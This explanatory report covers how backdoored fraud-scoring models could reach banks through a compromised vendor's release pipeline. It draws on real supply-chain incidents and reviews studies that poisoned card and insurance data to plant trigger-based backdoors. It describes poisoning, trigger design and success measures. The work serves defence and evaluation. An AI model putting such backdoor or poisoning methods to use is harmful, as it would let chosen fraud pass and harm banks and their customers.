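# Backdoored models delivered through compromised fraud-detection vendors

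## What does a fraud-detection vendor supply to a bank?

A fraud-detection vendor sells banks, insurers and payment firms software that identifies transactions likely to be fraudulent. The core of the product is a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour is learned from past examples rather than written by hand. The model gives each payment, insurance claim or login a fraud score, a number for how likely it is to be fraudulent, and the client acts on that score, often within a second. The vendor also supplies new versions of the model as criminals change their methods. Someone who altered the model before it left the vendor could therefore influence fraud decisions at every client that ran it.

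Much of the public detail about such products comes from one American company, FICO (Fair Isaac Corporation), which sells a fraud product called Falcon and also produces the credit score that most US lenders use. FICO states in its annual report for the year to September 2025 that most leading banks and card issuers rely on its products, as do insurers, retailers and telecommunications firms.

### One card payment

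Suppose a customer buys headphones for €180 from an online shop late in the evening. The shop passes the card details to its own bank, which sends an authorisation request over the card network to the bank that issued the card. The request is a short message in a fixed format, containing the card number, amount, currency, time, the shop's identity and line of business, and a code for how the customer presented the card. The issuing bank, or a processing company that works for it, must answer while the customer waits. Shops can also screen the order before they request authorisation. Cybersource's *Decision Manager*, a Visa-owned service for merchants, does this in less than 600 milliseconds on average.

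A single request contains little information about the person behind it, so the software keeps a profile of each card and updates it with every purchase. It uses the request and the profile to compute features, the model's input values, such as the ratio of €180 to the card's usual spending, the minutes since its last purchase, the number of purchases in the past hour, and whether the card has paid this shop before. Falcon also profiles merchants, according to FICO's *It’s Black Friday*, so that it can detect a run of payments that is unusual for a particular shop. The model turns the features into one score, which in Falcon is a whole number from 1 to 999.

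The bank then compares the score with a threshold, above which it declines the transaction or sends it for review. It might decline transactions that score above 950 and review those that score between 800 and 950. If the headphone purchase scores 310, the payment goes through.

Banks use the model together with a set of rules and a team of human analysts. FICO sells a rules engine alongside Falcon's scoring engine, and the company says that a client's business staff can write, test and deploy rules themselves. A rule might block every payment to a shop under investigation, whatever the score, or let through a payment that the customer has just confirmed by text message. The bank can add a rule in an afternoon, without waiting for the vendor. Analysts open the alerts in a case-management screen, look at the account, sometimes phone the customer, and mark the transaction as fraudulent or legitimate.

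Analysts depend heavily on the score to decide which payments to review. In an invented but realistic example, a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its threshold produces 5,000 alerts. If 600 of those alerts are real fraud, the other 4,400 fall on honest customers. The remaining 995,000 payments, including 400 frauds, go through without an analyst looking at them. A fraudulent payment with a low score therefore escapes both the automatic decline and human review, unless one of the bank's rules catches it. A lower threshold would catch more fraud, but it would also stop more honest purchases and need more staff.

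### Why the models are trees and networks, and why they keep changing

Payment data come as a table, with one row for each transaction and one column for each feature. For such tables many data scientists reach first for gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM are popular software for building them). Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount exceeds €150 and whether the card is new to the shop, and each path through the tests ends in a number. The training program builds the trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a transaction with features $x$, the finished model computes

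$$F(x) = F_0 + \eta \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x),$$

where $F_0$ is a starting value, $h_m(x)$ is the number that tree $m$ gives, $M$ is the count of trees, often in the hundreds, and $\eta$ is a small factor that stops any one tree from mattering too much. A standard formula, $1/(1+e^{-F(x)})$, turns the sum into a probability, which the vendor can stretch onto whatever scale it uses for scores.

Trees suit this data partly because they only compare a value with a cut-off, so they can use euros, minutes and country codes together without converting them to a common scale. They capture combinations easily. For example, a large amount or a new shop may be harmless on its own, but a large payment to a new shop at three in the morning is suspicious. Trees are also fast, and a few hundred run in milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

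Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums, need more data and more tuning. They are worth using when the order of a customer's purchases matters or when the vendor has an enormous history to learn from. FICO describes its Falcon system as feeding transaction profiles into neural networks that assess fraud risk in real time. FICO also builds models that learn without examples labelled as fraud and flag unusual behaviour, some of them from a single bank's own data.

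Fraud models of every type become less accurate over time, because criminals drop a method once banks begin to block it and honest customers change their habits. FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network* says that a new type of fraud can emerge in days, minutes or even seconds. But the first proof that a payment was fraudulent is often a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed card payment, which may come weeks or months after the purchase. So the vendor periodically gathers the newly confirmed cases, trains a new version of the model and ships it. The model usually stays fixed between releases, although the card profiles it reads change with every purchase.

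Retraining matters for security because clients expect, and pay for, small changes in scores with each new version. A shift in scores after an update is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong.

### Where the model runs

Vendors deliver their models in three main ways, and the client's control differs a good deal between them. The word "endpoint" here covers any place where the vendor's model runs for a client: a bank's server, the vendor's hosted service or a customer's phone. (Security staff normally use the word more narrowly, for laptops, phones and servers.)

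With vendor-hosted scoring, the client sends transaction data to the vendor's computers and gets a score back. The vendor decides when to replace the model, after giving any notice the contract requires, and one replacement can reach every client on the service at once. The client can compare scores over time and ask for documents about how the vendor built and tested the model, but it never receives the model.

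Other clients install the model on machines they control. FICO offers its software both hosted and on the customer's own infrastructure, and its card-fraud service can also run as a mixture of the two. The vendor ships these clients a model artifact, the file or files that hold the trained model. The artifact may come inside a container, a package that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. FICO advertises a containerised version of Falcon as a way to make updates easy. The vendor still writes each update, but the client chooses when to install it and can first run the new version beside the old one on the same traffic. The client can also confirm that the file it received is the one the vendor published. Reading the model is harder, because vendors treat their models as trade secrets and may encrypt them or forbid reverse engineering by contract. A client that did get the file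 open would find thousands of unlabelled numbers.

The last form is a software development kit, a bundle of ready-made code that the bank builds into its mobile app. It typically collects signals about the phone and how the customer handles it, such as whether a remote-control program is running during a transfer. It may send these signals to a server for scoring or compute part of the score on the phone. A new version of the kit normally reaches customers only when the bank releases a new version of its app and they install it, but a kit that can download settings or model files from the vendor's servers may change between releases. The bank rarely has the source code, but it can examine the compiled code and monitor what it sends over the network.

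A payment network can also sit between the vendor and the bank. PULSE, a US debit-card network owned by the card company Discover, runs FICO's Falcon on behalf of many card issuers and gives each its own rules. FICO credits the installation with a 25 per cent fall in false alarms and a 40 per cent rise in the value of fraud blocked. A small bank on such a network may depend on a model it did not choose, from a vendor it has no contract with.

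### A small number of suppliers

Fraud is rare, which pushes the market towards a few large vendors. According to Machine Learning Times, almost 1 per cent of card transactions were fraudulent when rival banks first agreed to pool their records, and the industry considered that a crisis. Even at that rate, a bank had about a hundred honest transactions for every fraudulent one, and few examples of any particular type of fraud. HNC Software combined the banks' data and trained models on all of it. FICO bought HNC, including its Falcon system, about ten years later.

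FICO counts more than 10,000 institutions contributing to its data pool, over 200 billion card transactions, and more than 4 billion payment cards protected by Falcon. An older FICO product page put Falcon's share at 65 per cent of the world's card accounts. These figures are FICO's own, and they measure Falcon's reach, not how many identical models are in use. FICO offers separate ready-made models for particular regions and types of card, and Falcon can also run models that a client has commissioned or bought elsewhere, so an attacker who altered one model would not automatically alter them all. Still, FICO builds its models from a shared body of data, and many clients also rely on FICO's dashboards to check whether their model's performance is slipping.

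Card networks have also been buying fraud-detection vendors. Visa completed its purchase of Featurespace, a British developer of real-time fraud detection, in December 2024 (Visa, 2024). HSBC, NatWest, Danske Bank and the payment processors TSYS and Worldpay have used Featurespace's technology, according to FStech's *Visa acquires AI payments protection firm Featurespace*. Visa already owned Decision Manager, which screened 3.2 billion transactions for merchants in 2023. Visa can now carry a payment on its network, score the payment's fraud risk for the merchant and sell a fraud score to the bank.

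The digital euro, an electronic form of cash that the European Central Bank (ECB) is preparing, would use a single fraud service for the whole currency. In October 2025 the ECB (2025) ranked the Portuguese-founded company Feedzai first for risk and fraud management and signed a framework agreement with it. Feedzai (2025) gives the agreement's estimated value as €79.1 million and its maximum as €237.3 million. nocash.ro (2025) reported that Feedzai's platform would score every payment, whether between individuals or to a shop, and that banks and other payment providers would weigh that score alongside their own controls. The consulting firm Capgemini came second, but the ECB will turn to it only if required, so Capgemini would serve as a replacement supplier and would not give each payment a second score.

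None of this is in operation. The ECB will not decide whether to issue the currency until the European Union has adopted the necessary law, which was still under negotiation in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that a pilot with 36 payment providers is due in the second half of 2027. Feedzai's existing business covers more than a billion consumers and $9 trillion in payments a year, according to Finovate's *Feedzai Unveils Fraud Intelligence Network, Feedzai IQ Score*.

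Actimize, the financial-crime division of the Israeli software company NICE, is another big vendor that may change hands. In September 2026 the Canadian investment firm Brookfield was in talks to buy it for $2 billion, according to Globes' *Brookfield in talks to buy Nice's Actimize for $2b* (2026). NICE's chief executive confirmed only an "exploratory process", A-Team Insight reported. A sale to an investment firm would not reduce the number of vendors, as a sale to a competitor could.

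### The terms for the attack

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. The attacker breaks into one company, and that company's ordinary deliveries carry the harm to its customers. Even sound defences may not help, because the customers have good reason to let the deliveries in.

A backdoored model behaves normally except on inputs that contain a certain pattern, called the trigger. In fraud detection, the trigger would be some combination of values in a transaction, and the most useful hidden behaviour for an attacker would be to give that transaction a low fraud score. Unlike a model that is simply inaccurate, a backdoored model would still catch other people's fraud, so its owner would have good reason to keep it. In *AI Experts Claim Bank AI Vulnerable to Cyber Attack* (2022), the payments analyst Tim Sloane raised the prospect of a "trojan model" spreading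 from a fraud-detection company to its endpoints.

An attacker breaks into a fraud-detection vendor and puts a backdoored model into a routine update. Once the vendor's clients install the update, the model scores ordinary payments as accurately as before but gives a low fraud score to any payment that contains the attacker's trigger.

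## How would a break-in at the vendor reach its clients?

A fraud-detection vendor's release pipeline is the set of systems it uses to train, package, sign and publish a model, and an intruder could alter the model at any stage. To produce an update, the vendor runs training code and libraries on training data and saves the resulting model in a model store. It then packages and signs the model and releases it through an update channel. The updated model runs on a client's machine or the vendor's own.

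Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe several weak points in the supply of openly shared models. An attacker may replace a model with a malicious one, or developers may train it on poisoned data or with a vulnerable version of a framework. A commercial vendor's pipeline has the same weak points. The detailed incident reports, however, come from ordinary software companies where intruders altered programs rather than models, so they are evidence about how a break-in reaches clients, and only indirectly about models.

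Each stage of a pipeline accepts what the previous stage hands over. A signing system, for instance, signs the package it receives and has no independent copy of the model to compare it with. The earlier an intruder changes the model, the more checks the altered model will pass.

### Training data, code and libraries

An intruder with access to the vendor's pool of past transactions could change their fraud labels or add records so that the trained model gives a certain kind of payment a low score. This is called data poisoning. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* gives the example of a periodically updated fraud-detection model that may fail to detect fraudulent transactions if an attacker tampers with its data sources. Everything after the data would be genuine, including the training run, the package and the signature, so the vendor would have to check the records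 to find the change, perhaps by comparing them with the labels that the banks originally sent.

Poisoned records would affect every model trained on them, which could include models for several regions and card types if the vendor uses a shared pool of training data. The records would also still be in the pool at the next retraining, whereas if the intruder had altered only a finished model file, the vendor would unknowingly replace it with a clean one at the next release. But poisoning gives the attacker less control over the result, because the vendor chooses the training settings and may discard odd records before training.

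Vendors write some of their training code and take the rest from open-source libraries, which outside programmers maintain. A change to a vendor's own code normally leaves a record in its source repository, where its staff can review it. Few companies review the libraries they install as carefully.

In December 2022 someone exploited that trust through PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. The attacker uploaded a false component to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public collection from which most Python programmers install software, and gave it the same name as a component in PyTorch's own collection. PyTorch (2022) explained that the installer took the public copy over PyTorch's own, so people who installed the "nightly" version, a daily build for trying out new features, received the false component. It sent files and login keys from their machines to the attacker.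 According to TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise*, a man who said he had uploaded the component said it "was not intended to be malicious".

The false component stole data, but malicious code on a training machine could also alter the models trained there. Reviewers who read only the vendor's own code would find nothing wrong. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* that attackers were turning from known software flaws to manipulating maintainers and users, which is harder for bug scanners to detect. The stable release of PyTorch was unaffected, but every vendor that installed the newest version each night would have received the false component. A software library is the only point in the pipeline where a single change could reach several competing vendors at once.

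### The model store and packaging

Training produces a file of numbers, which the vendor saves in a model store until release, usually with a version number and test results. An intruder who could write to the store could replace the file with an altered one, which would then go to that model's clients. The stored test results would still be those of the original. To catch the swap, the vendor would need to record a fingerprint of the model at the end of training (a short code computed from the file's contents), keep it somewhere the intruder could not change, and compare it with the file's fingerprint at packaging.

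Packaging turns the stored model into a product that a client can run. The vendor may convert the model to a faster format, add the code that computes its input features, and put everything into a container. An intruder at this stage could alter the model or only the code around it. If the altered code computes false features for a payment, a sound model will return the wrong score, and a client that examined only the model would miss the tampering.

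The best-documented attack on packaging happened at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. That October they inserted test code into Orion as a trial run. From February 2020 they inserted a hidden means of remote access, which the company sent to customers in several updates.

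The intruders made their change in SolarWinds' automated build system, which turns source code into a finished program. A program they had planted there waited until the system began to compile Orion and then replaced one source file, according to an analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike that The Hacker News (2021) reported. SolarWinds found that the intruders had never modified its source code repository, so its developers could have read every line there without finding the malicious code. The intruders had also reached the company's code-signing systems.

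SolarWinds responded to its breach by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own user credentials, and comparing the results. To avoid detection, an intruder must now make the same change in all three. A fraud vendor could do this for packaging, since packaging the same model twice can produce identical files. Training is harder to repeat exactly because many training programs use random numbers, and large jobs split among processors may do the arithmetic in a different order each time. Unless the vendor removes those sources of variation, two training runs can produce slightly different models without any tampering, so a mismatch is poor evidence of it.

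### Signing and the update channel

A model signature is cryptographic proof that a model has not changed since a named party signed it. If an intruder alters the model before the vendor signs it, the vendor signs the altered version, and the client's signature check succeeds.

Customers of 3CX, which makes software for business calls and video meetings, received a compromised product in March 2023. Galinkin, Samuels and colleagues (2023), of the security firm Rapid7, described malicious activity coming from a legitimate, signed 3CX program. Existing users received the malicious code in an update, according to SiliconANGLE's *3CX breach linked to software supply chain attack on third party* (2023).

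The attack on 3CX itself began with another company's software. In 2022 a 3CX employee installed X_TRADER, a program for trading futures, on a personal computer. The copy came from the website of its maker, Trading Technologies, and had a valid signature, but attackers had already put malware in it. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the attackers stole the employee's work login, entered 3CX's network within two days, and eventually took over the systems that built the Windows and Mac versions of its program. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, had high confidence in a North Korean connection. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* calls this the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise leading to another.

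Trading Technologies rejected the term "supply-chain attack". A spokesperson told Zero Day that the company had no relationship with 3CX and had already retired X_TRADER (*Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*). The lack of a relationship makes the case more troubling for a bank that relies on supplier lists, because 3CX would not have listed Trading Technologies as a supplier.

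Ultralytics, an AI company known for image-recognition software, lost control of its release process in December 2024. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) reported in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that four versions of its package contained a program that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. The first appeared on the evening of 4 December, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), and the last two came three days later.

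Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack seemed to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, the system that records where a package came from. William Woodruff, whose firm Trail of Bits helped build that system, disagreed. According to Socket, he said the malicious packages had valid records and blamed poor security in Ultralytics' own build and release process. PyPI (2024) said the records and public logs allowed investigators to trace the attack while it was still under way. For the later pair of releases, the attacker skipped Ultralytics' build system and published directly with a stolen access token.

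An intruder who controls the update channel can ignore the model store and the build system in the same way. LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to different AI models, suffered such an attack on 24 March 2026. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), traced it to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. The build system did not restrict Trivy to a fixed version, and it kept the credentials for publishing LiteLLM where the scanner could read them. A compromised copy of Trivy exposed those credentials, and the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. The company found no malicious code in its main source code. The two versions collected passwords and other secrets from the machines that installed them, according to PyPI (2026).

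If a fraud vendor used a private download site, an intruder could choose which clients received the altered model, perhaps sending it to one bank and the genuine model to the others. Fewer people could then notice the tampering, although clients could expose it by comparing the fingerprints of their files. A signature made on a separate system would also help if the client checked it.

LiteLLM replaced its release pipeline within days of the March attack and had published a clean version through the new one by 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026). According to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, the new pipeline ran tests and security scans in isolated environments, used no long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, and signed release images. These stronger publishing controls did not prevent a second compromise. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM (2026) reported, "our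 own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version. Enterprise customers who ran a separate private release were not affected, so keeping releases separate can at least limit how many clients one alteration reaches.

### Hosted, installed and in-app models

The last stage is the runtime, the software that loads the model and computes the scores. On a bank's own server, it may include add-ons that speed up the calculations on particular chips. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that package signing identifies the add-on the bank installed, but not what it does to the model's numbers when it runs. Tampering with one bank's runtime would not affect other banks. But a vendor that delivers its model in a container also supplies much of the runtime, and any change to it would reach every client that installs the container.

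If an intruder altered a model hosted by the vendor, the change would reach all clients at once, and they could not inspect the model file or postpone installing it. The intruder could also restore the original model after using the backdoor. A client bank might then have no evidence except its own log of transactions and scores.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, lists "silent substitution" among the threats to AI models. Sharif is concerned with providers that quietly switch to a cheaper model, but clients of a fraud-detection service would be equally unaware if an intruder switched the model. Sharif proposes that hosted services sign every output and tie the signature to a particular model, which no production system did at the time. The proposal was an individual draft, due to expire in October 2026, and not an agreed standard.

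A client with an installed model, such as a bank, can delay an update and wait for news of a problem. SolarWinds said the attack could not have harmed customers who had downloaded an altered Orion update but never installed it.

Delaying updates protects a bank only if someone discovers the problem during the delay. Holding back LiteLLM's March versions for a day would have been enough, but a bank that held back Orion's first altered update for three months would still have installed it, because nobody had yet noticed anything wrong. Delay also carries a risk for fraud teams, since an older model may miss the newest kinds of fraud.

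Withdrawing a bad update does not remove the copies clients have already downloaded. The altered X_TRADER stayed on its maker's website until August 2022, yet at least four organisations, two of them in financial trading, installed it between September and November, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. A fraud-detection vendor that discovered a backdoored release would need to know which clients had downloaded it and persuade each one to delete it.

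On phones, the bank signs the app that contains the vendor's development kit, so an alteration made at the vendor could reach customers under the bank's signature. Some customers would install the update within hours and others after months. A recall would be just as uneven, unless the bank could block old versions of the app from connecting to its servers.

Models inside apps are also exposed to outsiders, because anyone can download an app and extract its files. *DeepPayload* (Li et al., 2021) showed that a backdoor could be added to a finished neural network without its training data, and identified 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including security-critical ones. That count is five years old and covers many kinds of apps, so it does not show how many banking apps are exposed today. The method remains relevant because it means an intruder could alter a model without access to the vendor's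 training system. An intruder at the vendor could also reach users through the bank's official release, whereas an outsider would have to persuade people to install an altered copy of the app.

### How long would it take to notice?

The software cases differ greatly in how long the altered product went undetected.

| Product | When customers could get the altered version | Known reach | Discovery | Source |
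|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | Late March to early June 2020 | Nearly 18,000 customers could have received it; fewer than 100 were compromised | November 2020 | GAO |
| X_TRADER | November 2021 to August 2022 | 97 downloads | Mandiant told the maker in April 2023 | Zero Day, Zero Day |
| PyTorch nightly | 25 to 30 December 2022 | More than 2,300 downloads | 30 December 2022 | PyTorch, Infosecurity Magazine |
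| 3CX | March 2023 | Some systems among more than 600,000 customers | Customers noticed around 22 March; public a week later | MITRE, SiliconANGLE |
| Ultralytics | Intervals between 4 and 7 December 2024, the longest about 12 hours | Four versions | PyPI removed the first on 5 December | Snyk |
| LiteLLM, first attack | About 40 minutes on 24 March 2026 | Two versions | Same day | Dholakia and Jaff |
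| LiteLLM, second attack | 21 October 2026 | One version; private enterprise release unaffected | Same day | LiteLLM |

The malicious code in the public Python packages was discovered within days, and in most cases within hours. Many people install such packages and can inspect their contents. A proprietary fraud model has fewer users, and its contract may forbid clients to reverse-engineer it. In that respect it is closer to Orion, which customers ran for months before a security firm discovered the intrusion.

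Luck also played a part, because LiteLLM's March malware had a bug that crashed the machines it ran on, according to Trend Micro, which thought better-written malware would have gone unnoticed. Orion's malicious code had no such bug. It lay dormant for about two weeks after installation and then tried to contact the attackers' servers. SolarWinds says customers who ran Orion on a server without internet access could not have been harmed.

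An attacker could send the trigger in an ordinary payment request, and the backdoored model would return an ordinary low fraud score. The backdoor would need no other connection, so it would still work if the bank cut the server off from the internet, as long as payments still reached the model. A network monitor would detect no unusual connection. The bank might first learn of the losses from chargebacks weeks later, and these would look much like any other fraud the model had missed.

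The vendor could still detect the break-in itself, for example through a strange login or an unexplained program on a build server. SolarWinds had the same chance, but the intruders were in its systems for at least nine months before they made their first test.

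## What would a backdoored fraud model do?

Researchers have put backdoors into models trained on card transactions, insurance claims and other tables of data. The backdoors' success rates range from almost 100 per cent to almost zero. The highest figures are easy to misread, because fraud is so rare that a model can approve nearly everything without a backdoor.

### Three ways to misuse the model

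An intruder who can change a vendor's model could let chosen fraudulent transactions through, disrupt payments in general, or run malicious code on the clients' machines.

An intruder has a reason to hide a backdoor in what the model has learned only if the goal is to let chosen frauds through, because the bank must then keep trusting the model's other scores. An intruder who controls the scoring program could do this more simply by adding a line of code that lowers the score of certain payments, but a reviewer who read the program could find that line. A backdoored model contains no such line, because the backdoor comes from the combined effect of thousands of numbers.

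An attacker can disrupt payments without any hidden behaviour in the model. In the formula for boosted trees given earlier, every score builds on the same starting value $F_0$, so changing it moves all the scores. If every score at the invented bank in the earlier example rose above the threshold, the bank would stop a million payments a day and customers would complain within minutes. If every score fell to the bottom of the scale, the analysts would have no new alerts and would soon ask why. In the standard security terms used in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (Kühlem, Otten and colleagues, 2024), a model loses integrity when it misjudges malicious inputs, and loses availability when it misjudges so many regular inputs that the system cannot work normally.

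Hostile code in a model file can do harm even while the model scores every payment correctly. Some model formats can hold program instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that opens such a file runs the instructions. The best-known is pickle, which is built into the Python programming language. The instructions could steal passwords or customer data from the bank's server, as the malicious LiteLLM packages did on the machines that installed them. A format that stores only numbers and the structure of the trees prevents this, but it doesn't protect against a backdoor, which also consists of numbers.

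### The definition

Let $f$ be the clean model and $f^*$ the altered one. Let $x$ be the features of a payment, $T(x)$ the same payment with the trigger added, and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants, such as "legitimate". In the definition that Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, give for tables of data, a successful backdoor meets two conditions:

$$f^*(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ for ordinary } x, \qquad f^*(T(x)) = y_t \ \text{ for every } x.$$

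A fraud model's label depends on the client's threshold. If $s^*(x)$ is the altered model's score and $\tau$ the bank's threshold for review, the attacker needs $s^*(T(x)) \le \tau$. With the earlier thresholds of 800 for review and 950 for an automatic decline, a backdoor that lowers a fraudulent payment's score from 970 to 850 avoids the automatic decline, but the payment still goes to an analyst. Clients set their own thresholds, so a backdoor that succeeds at one bank could fail at another with a lower threshold.

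Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor more broadly, as a hidden task that a model learns alongside its main task and switches to when a trigger is present. The trigger can be something that already occurs in normal inputs. In one of their examples, a model that judges film reviews rates every review containing a certain name as positive, so nobody has to tamper with a review to activate the backdoor. A fraudster could likewise activate one by making a payment with the right values, without access to the bank's systems.

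The definition also explains why a trigger has to be rare. The two tasks require different answers on the same inputs, so a model cannot do both well if many ordinary inputs contain the trigger. A fraud model with a common trigger would also miss other criminals' fraud, and the vendor would be more likely to notice.

### How to measure success

Researchers usually report two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that get the correct one:

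$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(T(x_j)) = y_t\right], \qquad \text{CA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of triggered test inputs, $n$ is the number of ordinary ones, and $y_i$ is the correct label. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Both numbers can be misleading when fraud is rare. Out of a million payments a day, the invented bank's model misclassifies 4,400 honest ones and 400 of the 1,000 frauds, so its accuracy is 99.52 per cent. A useless model that never raised an alert would misclassify only the 1,000 frauds, so its accuracy would be 99.9 per cent. Two other measures are more informative: recall, the share of frauds that the model catches (60 per cent here), and precision, the share of alerts that are real fraud (12 per cent).

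The attack success rate depends on which payments the researcher tests. If the bank added a harmless mark to all one million payments, its clean model would approve 995,000 of them, a "success rate" of 99.5 per cent with no backdoor present. A fair test of whether the backdoor helps the attacker would use only fraudulent payments and compare the altered model with the clean one. The clean model already misses 40 per cent of frauds, so a backdoor that let 99 per cent through would add 59 percentage points.

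The comparison should use the same triggered payments for both models, because a trigger changes real feature values and may change a clean model's answer too. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in particle-physics data, where one trigger led even the clean model to give the attacker's label in most cases.

### Card payments

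Tajalli and colleagues tested their attack, CatBack, on five datasets, including a public collection of 284,807 card transactions, about 0.2 per cent of which were fraudulent. They poisoned 1 to 10 per cent of the training data and trained three kinds of neural network and an XGBoost model. For XGBoost, they worked out the trigger on one of the neural networks, so the attack did not rely on knowing which kind of model the victim would train.

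With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 99.96 per cent, against 99.95 per cent for an unpoisoned model. The attack success rate was 99.93 per cent when the attacker wanted the label "fraud" and 99.87 per cent when the attacker wanted "legitimate". These two rates are very different as evidence, even though they are nearly equal.

The result for "fraud" is strong evidence that the model learned the trigger, because a clean model labels only about 0.2 per cent of these transactions as fraudulent, while the backdoored model labels almost every triggered one as fraudulent. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a bank refuse honest payments that carry the trigger.

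The result for "legitimate" is the one a thief would care about, but it shows very little because about 99.8 per cent of the transactions are legitimate anyway. Tajalli and colleagues do not state whether they excluded these when they measured the success rate, but their numbers suggest that they did not. The whole dataset contains only about 500 or 600 frauds. With 600 frauds, one failure would give a success rate of 99.83 per cent, and no failures would give 100 per cent. The reported rate of 99.87 per cent falls between the two, so it cannot come from a single test on frauds alone.

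Another of their results suggests the same thing. After they removed the backdoor from one of the neural networks, the success rate for the label "fraud" fell to 0.15 per cent, close to the share of real frauds in the data. One would expect this if the test included real frauds and the repaired model correctly flagged them.

The test probably covered all the transactions, in which case a clean model would have scored about as well as the backdoored one. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether the attack worked. The model may also have learned little from the training. Tajalli and colleagues chose the records to poison at random, so only about two of every 1,000 they labelled "legitimate" had been frauds.

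The other card results concern the label "fraud" and are more informative. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the data still had a success rate between 99.39 and 99.87 per cent, depending on the model. On Google's AutoML, a commercial service that chooses and trains a model automatically, the attack reached 100 per cent with 2 per cent of the data poisoned, and the service gave no warning. Two older and simpler attacks did about as well on the card data, so the high rates are due more to the data than to CatBack's method.

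In all these tests the researchers wrote the trigger directly into the table. A real fraudster sends a payment, and the bank's software computes the features from that payment and the card's history. In the public card data, 28 of the 30 features are also mathematical combinations of the original values, used to protect the cardholders. The experiment therefore does not show whether anyone could make a real payment that produced the trigger.

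### Insurance claims

Kühlem and colleagues, several of whom work for the German insurer Debeka, tried to make models pass fraudulent-looking claims as legitimate, which is the kind of misclassification that matters for theft. They used 15,420 real vehicle-insurance claims that an insurer had released, of which 923 (6 per cent) were fraudulent. They trained one model with LightGBM and one small neural network.

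Both models caught 95.7 per cent of the frauds in the test set, but only about 12 per cent of their alerts were correct. The LightGBM model flagged 727 of 1,542 test claims, almost half. Kühlem and colleagues accepted the false alerts because they wanted a model to select claims for staff to check, and a missed fraud costs more than a wasted check. Two studies had reported far better results on the same data, but the team could not retrace how those studies got them.

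To attack the models, the team invented three claims, each containing a fixed pattern of values, and labelled them legitimate. They added up to 1,000 copies of one claim at a time to the 12,335 training claims and retrained the models. Then they checked whether the models would pass that claim and 20 variations that shared only its pattern. The variations were needed to test for a backdoor because a model could pass the original claim by memorising it.

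The attack mostly failed. In most cases, the models needed at least 200 copies before they passed even the exact claim. For one pattern, the neural network passed the exact claim after 40 copies but needed more than 200 to pass the variations, and LightGBM needed still more. For another pattern, the variations never passed, even with 1,000 copies.

The team then repeated the attack with added claims that shared only the pattern. These claims would look less suspicious in the training data. LightGBM resisted all three patterns. The neural network eventually passed one of the invented claims, but it did not reliably pass the variations even after 1,000 additions. Precision and recall stayed level throughout, so a vendor monitoring only those two measures would not have noticed the attempts.

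The same method worked very well on the team's other data, about 13,900 health-insurance records used to predict how much a customer would claim. Adding a single record halved the prediction for an identical customer, and adding a few more lowered it for other customers who shared the pattern. The models' average error hardly changed. An attacker could use this to get cheap insurance, but predicting claims is a different task from detecting fraud.

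### Why do the results differ so much?

The card and insurance studies differ less in the amount of poisoned data than their conclusions suggest. Kühlem and colleagues consider 200 added claims unrealistic, but that is only 1.6 per cent of their training data, within the range of 1 to 10 per cent that Tajalli and colleagues poisoned. Two hundred is a lot for an outsider who has to submit each false claim, but not for someone who can edit the database.

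A difference remains, because some of the insurance attacks failed even with 1,000 claims, about 8 per cent of the original training set. One reason may be that the insurance models readily flagged claims as fraud, which Kühlem and colleagues think made it harder to make them label a fraudulent claim "legitimate". The CatBack team also used a computer to search for an effective trigger, while the insurance team wrote its claims by hand and kept them plausible.

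The size of the model also matters. The neural network for vehicle fraud had 701 adjustable numbers, and the one for health claims had 52,291. When the insurance team made its LightGBM model for vehicle claims much more complex, the model became far easier to attack. Making the neural networks larger made only a small difference. A commercial fraud model is probably much more complex than the basic models in this study, so their resistance is weak evidence that a vendor's model would resist too.

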